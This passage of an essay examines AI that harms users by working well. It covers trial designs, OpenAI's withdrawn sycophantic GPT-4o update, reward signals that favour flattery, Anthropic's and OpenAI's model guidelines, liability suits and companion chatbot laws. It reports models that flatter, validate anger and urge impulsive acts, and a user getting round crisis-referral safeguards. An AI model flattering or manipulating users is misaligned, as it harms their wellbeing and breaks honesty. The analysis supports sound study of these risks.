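Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 5.5 in September. A six-month trial of Opus 4.6 that began at its release would have finished in August, four months after Opus 4.7 came out. By the time the researchers had analysed the results, many users would have moved on to Opus 5.5.

How well an old trial applies to a newer model depends on what changed between them. On the *EUDAIMONIA* checks, the three Claude models had similar failure rates, between 28.6% and 30.8%, so the results of a trial of the first might still apply in part to the last. But a trial of Grok-3 would be a poor guide to Grok-4.7. Cheap benchmarks could help researchers judge whether an old trial still applies, as long as they count the behaviours that caused the effect.

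Trials of a design choice should stay relevant longer than trials of a named model, because developers of the next model will also have to choose between hints and full answers, or between a warm manner and a cool one. Researchers can also let the model update during the trial while keeping the difference between the groups. This tests the service as people actually use it, but if the effect changed halfway through, researchers would struggle to tell which version was responsible.

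### Taking the AI away

Before releasing a new model, a developer can pay people to practise with it and then test them without it, as in the fraction experiments. This short withdrawal test would probably have caught the second algebra student's problem. A careful developer would repeat the test weeks later with different problems, to see whether the gap lasts.

The comparison group matters as much as the test. People who never had the AI make the best comparison, but they are getting harder to find. Researchers can instead compare a long break from it with a short one, as in the two-week experiment. This measures the effect of stopping, which isn't quite the reverse of the effect of starting, because everyone around the participants still uses AI.

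Researchers would want to know whether people who take a break from a companion chatbot go back to friends or simply miss the chatbot, and two weeks may be too short to find out.

### Releasing in stages

A developer could overcome some of these limits by treating the release as a trial. Suppose it gave a new version to 50,000 randomly chosen users and kept another 50,000 on the old one for three months. If half of each group answered the surveys, the trial could just about detect a risk that had doubled from 1 in 1,000. It would also test the current model in people's own homes, with whatever they wanted to talk about. The trial at 19 universities and the study of American veterans' hospitals used similar designs.

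This is only a partial answer. It compares the new version with the old one, so if both make people lonelier by the same amount, the test will show no difference. Users in the comparison group can also open a rival's chatbot, which could distort the results. Those who are doing badly may be the least likely to answer a survey, and three months is still too short for some harms to appear.

A staged release exposes fewer people to the same risk than a release to everyone at once, and it provides a comparison group for learning about that risk. This makes it hard to condemn as an experiment on customers for the exposure alone. Making some people wait is also defensible while nobody knows which version is better for them. Measuring how the product affects customers' lives needs more justification. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of use has not agreed to let a company track her loneliness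 or her marriage, so the developer should ask her separately and let her leave the study without losing the product.

Children and people in crisis are the hardest to study because they are the least able to give meaningful consent, but researchers who leave them out will learn little about the users whom the product may harm most. One cautious approach is to test the new version on adult volunteers first, and extend it to more vulnerable users only after seeing the results. The developer would also need to have someone who doesn't profit from the launch decide in advance what result would stop the release.

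## What developers promise and what laws require

In April 2025 OpenAI had a vague doubt about an update to its model GPT-4o but released it anyway. ChatGPT users began receiving the update on 24 April, and OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

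### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the update. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and there was no release test for sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

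OpenAI then gave the new model to a small number of users. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side replies and how they used the product, and concluded that they liked the model.

Expert testers talk at length with each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good scores and satisfied users and released the update, a decision it now calls wrong.

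OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier chats also made the flattery worse.

An example with invented scores shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight, then

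frank reply = 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 8 − 3*w*

flattering reply = 6(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 6 + 3*w*

The flattering reply scores higher than the frank one once *w* exceeds one third. If two changes each moved a fifth of the weight towards pleasing users, each would pass when tested separately, because the frank reply would still score higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. With both changes in place, the flattering reply would score higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

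The update failed OpenAI's own written standard, even though it did well on the measures the company used to decide whether to launch it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models had "an entire section" against sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and said it would publish known limitations even for small updates. It admitted that it had not focused on how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

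These changes are sensible, and they should catch the next model that flatters users. They would do less to protect the algebra student. An expert can notice flattery in an afternoon, and OpenAI could see within a weekend that something was wrong. But a chatbot that gives clear, correct solutions would seem fine to every tester, and its effect on her exam would appear months later.

### Reliance that a person would endorse

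Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values it wants the model to have, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. The document lists what Claude should attend to when someone asks for help: the immediate request, the goal behind it, standards the person hasn't spelled out, the person's right to make their own decisions, and their long-term well-being.

Askell and Carlsmith accept the kinds of reliance that a person would "endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should just write it. Claude should act differently if the person has said she wants to get better at programming, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other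 sources of support.

Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to. This is close to the distinction between liking something and wanting it. Anthropic considers flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation corrosive, and rules out even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwelcome present.

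Askell and Carlsmith worry just as much about a model that lectures people who didn't ask for ethical guidance, or that is condescending about people's ability to make their own decisions. They suggest imagining two reporters, one writing about harm done by AI assistants and the other about preachy ones, and asking whether either would want to use the reply in a story.

Claude is also not allowed to secretly do a worse job. If it holds something back, it has to make that clear. It could therefore give the algebra student only a hint and tell her why, but it couldn't present the hint as its best effort.

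Much depends on how Claude interprets "endorse on reflection", but it usually sees only one request and has to guess what the person would think of their reliance next year. Anthropic mostly prefers such judgment to fixed rules. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a rule to always recommend professional help, for example, could teach Claude to care more about covering itself than about the person. They admit that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. This is a serious drawback for slow harms, because a tester can check whether Claude followed a rule but can hardly check whether a stranger would have endorsed an answer.

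### OpenAI's version

OpenAI sets out its aims in the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. One of that version's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The others are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, and care. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already had a section meant to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant.

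In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to alignment myopia, in which OpenAI criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how a user might respond if she saw consequences she had overlooked or had a chance to think. For instance, if she is about to send an angry email, it can mention that she might regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

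In practice the two companies' positions seem close. Suppose the student says in September that she wants to pass algebra, then asks for just the answer to a problem in November. Claude would have reason to offer a hint first, because she has said she wants to learn. An OpenAI model could remind her of the exam. If she still wanted the answer, both would presumably give it. Neither document offers much protection to a student who never mentions the exam.

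Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model how to handle difficult cases. Most cases in which an assistant does harm by working well are difficult, because people can reasonably disagree about them. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI played down instructions to love humanity and be curious, which it had treated as matters of style.

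### Whether the models follow the documents

OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. OpenAI has published tests that measure how well its models follow the spec. Anthropic reports how Claude does on tests of sycophancy and of conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Outside tests suggest that models only partly follow their developers' stated intentions, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both failed many of the *EUDAIMONIA* checks. All these tests, like OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, grade replies, so a perfect score would show that a model follows its developer's aims, but not that its users are better off.

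Developers have also changed the products around the models. In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a study mode, which uses questions to guide students towards an answer, and within days it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. The best evidence for study modes is indirect and mixed. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey prevented a loss in exam scores, but a similar design elsewhere did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. Students can also switch study mode off, and they are most likely to do so when they are tired and homework is due.

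Break reminders suit people who lose track of time, but they would not have helped most participants in the four-week companion trial, who grew attached to a chatbot while using it for five to ten minutes a day.

### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

The largest developers also publish frameworks for severe risks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, alongside abilities such as hacking, until April 2025. It then left persuasion to its Model Spec and its rules on political use. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, last revised in July 2026, as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

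OpenAI's choice is defensible. A shift in opinion that mostly wears off within a month is far from catastrophic. Rules on political use also apply to the person running a campaign, who is often the real problem. But a developer who stops tracking an ability may be slow to notice when a new model gets much better at it.

Google DeepMind's choice is harder to carry out. Its own experiments suggest that counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to measure their effect, so a framework that sets a limit on manipulation needs experiments with people, which are slow.

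### Products that are defective by design

A company that breaks its own promises may face no legal consequences, or it may be sued. In American law, a product can be defective even if the factory made it perfectly. A kettle whose handle falls off because a worker left out a screw has a manufacturing defect. If the design itself makes the handle burn the user's hand, every kettle of that model has a design defect. Courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger. Design defects are the closest product law comes to the idea of harm caused by a product working well.

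The idea has been tested mainly in lawsuits against Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. She argued, among other things, that the app's design was defective. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go forward, treating the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

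These lawsuits only partly concern harm from a product that works well. A teenager may become attached to a companion chatbot because it performs well, but some families also allege that chatbots encouraged suicide or violence, which any developer would consider an error.

Knox and colleagues say a plaintiff could also argue that the company failed to take reasonable care, or that it failed to warn of a danger such as addictiveness. They are doubtful about all three arguments. Courts have mostly rejected similar claims against the makers of video games, fast food and social media. Companies argued successfully that the plaintiff was already prone to obsessive behaviour, that nobody could have foreseen a suicide or a crime, or that the danger was too obvious to need a warning. The constitutional protection of speech also helped them. Failure-to-warn claims have recently done somewhat better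 where a company demonstrably knew of a danger and did nothing.

The argument about obsessive plaintiffs is reverse causation brought into court, and experiments may not defeat it. A plaintiff generally has to show that the design more likely than not caused her injury. Suppose a share *R*₁ of users come to harm with the actual design and a share *R*₀ with the safer alternative. If the actual design never protects anyone, the chance that it caused the harm to a particular injured user is about

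(*R*₁ − *R*₀) / *R*₁

In the four-week trial, roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot came to like it less but want it more, compared with 21% of those with a cold one. The formula gives a probability of about 0.16 that the warm design caused this pattern in a given user who showed it. Even if the pattern counted as an injury, which it probably wouldn't, about five in six of these users would have shown it with a cold chatbot too. The warm design would have to more than double the risk for the probability to exceed one half. Evidence that would worry a public health official can therefore be far too weak to prove an individual plaintiff's case.

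A plaintiff's chances also depend on the kind of harm. Knox and colleagues explain that American injury law is built around physical harm. For purely emotional harm, such as depression in someone whose AI companion has isolated her, a plaintiff would have to show that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe distress and behaved beyond the bounds of human decency. For people who lose only money, the user agreement they accepted is an obstacle, and gamblers rarely win when they sue casinos for exploiting their addiction. State laws against unfair and deceptive business practices may offer another route. The algebra student, who has lost a grade and some practice, has almost no chance of winning a lawsuit.

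### Laws for companion chatbots

Legislators can impose duties on a product before anyone proves an injury. The table lists some of the rules that come closest to addressing the harm AI causes by working well.

| Rule | Main duties | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial; remind known minors of this every three hours and suggest a break; have a protocol on suicide and self-harm | In force since January 2026 |
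| New York's companion law | Remind users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a human; respond to signs of self-harm | In force since November 2025 |
| Utah's law on mental health chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is not human; protect users' data; limit advertising to them | Passed by 2025 |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Do not use manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
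| China's rules on human-like AI services | Remind users after two hours; do not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal | Draft published in December 2025 |

The American laws apply to a companion that works exactly as its developer intended. But a reminder that the chatbot isn't human mainly helps people who have been fooled, and the evidence suggests many attached users haven't been. Participants in the four-week trial knew they were talking to an AI and still felt sad when the trial ended. An AI label also did not make sycophantic replies detectably less convincing. Reminders every three hours don't reach anyone who talks to a companion for twenty minutes every night.

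The suicide protocols address a much more serious harm, but they mostly cover cases where the AI fails. Knox and colleagues say it is unclear how effective California's safeguards will be, or how effective they must be to satisfy the law. One user had already found a way around a chatbot's referrals to crisis services.

The European ban is narrower than it sounds. It covers techniques that work below a person's awareness, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, if they distort people's behaviour, whether or not the developer intended that. But the technique must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An AI companion that invented a crisis to stop its user from leaving might fall under the ban. A chatbot that gave a tenant twenty true findings in favour of rent control probably wouldn't,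 because she would be better informed than before, though only about one side.

It is also unclear how the rest of the AI Act applies to companions. Knox and colleagues consider whether companions might count as emotion recognition systems, which the Act treats as high-risk and makes subject to duties such as risk management. But they note that the legislators seem to have had in mind systems that categorise people from their faces or other bodily data. If companions count only as general-purpose models, their developers have fewer duties.

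China's draft comes closest to addressing the problem because it concerns the product's purpose. But a ban on aiming for dependence may miss unintended dependence. A developer might adjust an AI companion's warmth only to please users and end up near the level at which attachment peaked in the four-week trial. That developer could truthfully deny having wanted anyone to depend on the companion.

Knox and colleagues also mention a proposed US federal bill that would ban AI companions for minors. The ban would spare regulators from deciding which designs are harmful, but it would also take companions away from any lonely teenagers who benefit from them.

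### Revenue, trust and liability

Commercial incentives explain much of the worry about these products. A developer usually earns more if people keep coming back, and someone who can't write without an assistant is unlikely to cancel it. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. OpenAI included usage patterns among its measures of success when it tested the GPT-4o update. Askell and Carlsmith call Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success, and in the same document they tell it not to foster excessive engagement.

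More use doesn't always benefit the developer, however. The developer pays for the computing power behind each reply, so a flat-fee subscriber who chats for hours may be less profitable than one who asks two useful questions a day. A company that buys an assistant for its staff wants finished work and has no reason to pay for long conversations.

Trust and liability also push developers towards caution. OpenAI withdrew an update that its test users had liked, and its 2025 Spec listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as a goal. After lawsuits and bad publicity, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats, before a court had found it liable. Knox and colleagues argue that regulation could help developers too, by reducing uncertainty about what the law requires of them.

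These pressures work best on harms that people can see and trace to a product. Users of the covertly slanted assistant in the persuasion experiment were less willing to recommend it, but the Turkish students who learned less with GPT Base didn't realise it. Customers who don't notice a loss won't leave or call a lawyer because of it. Institutions are better placed to notice, since a school, for example, can compare the exam results of classes with and without an AI tutor and cancel the contract if the tutor doesn't help. Someone who pays for an AI companion at home can't compare her evenings with the ones she would have had without it.
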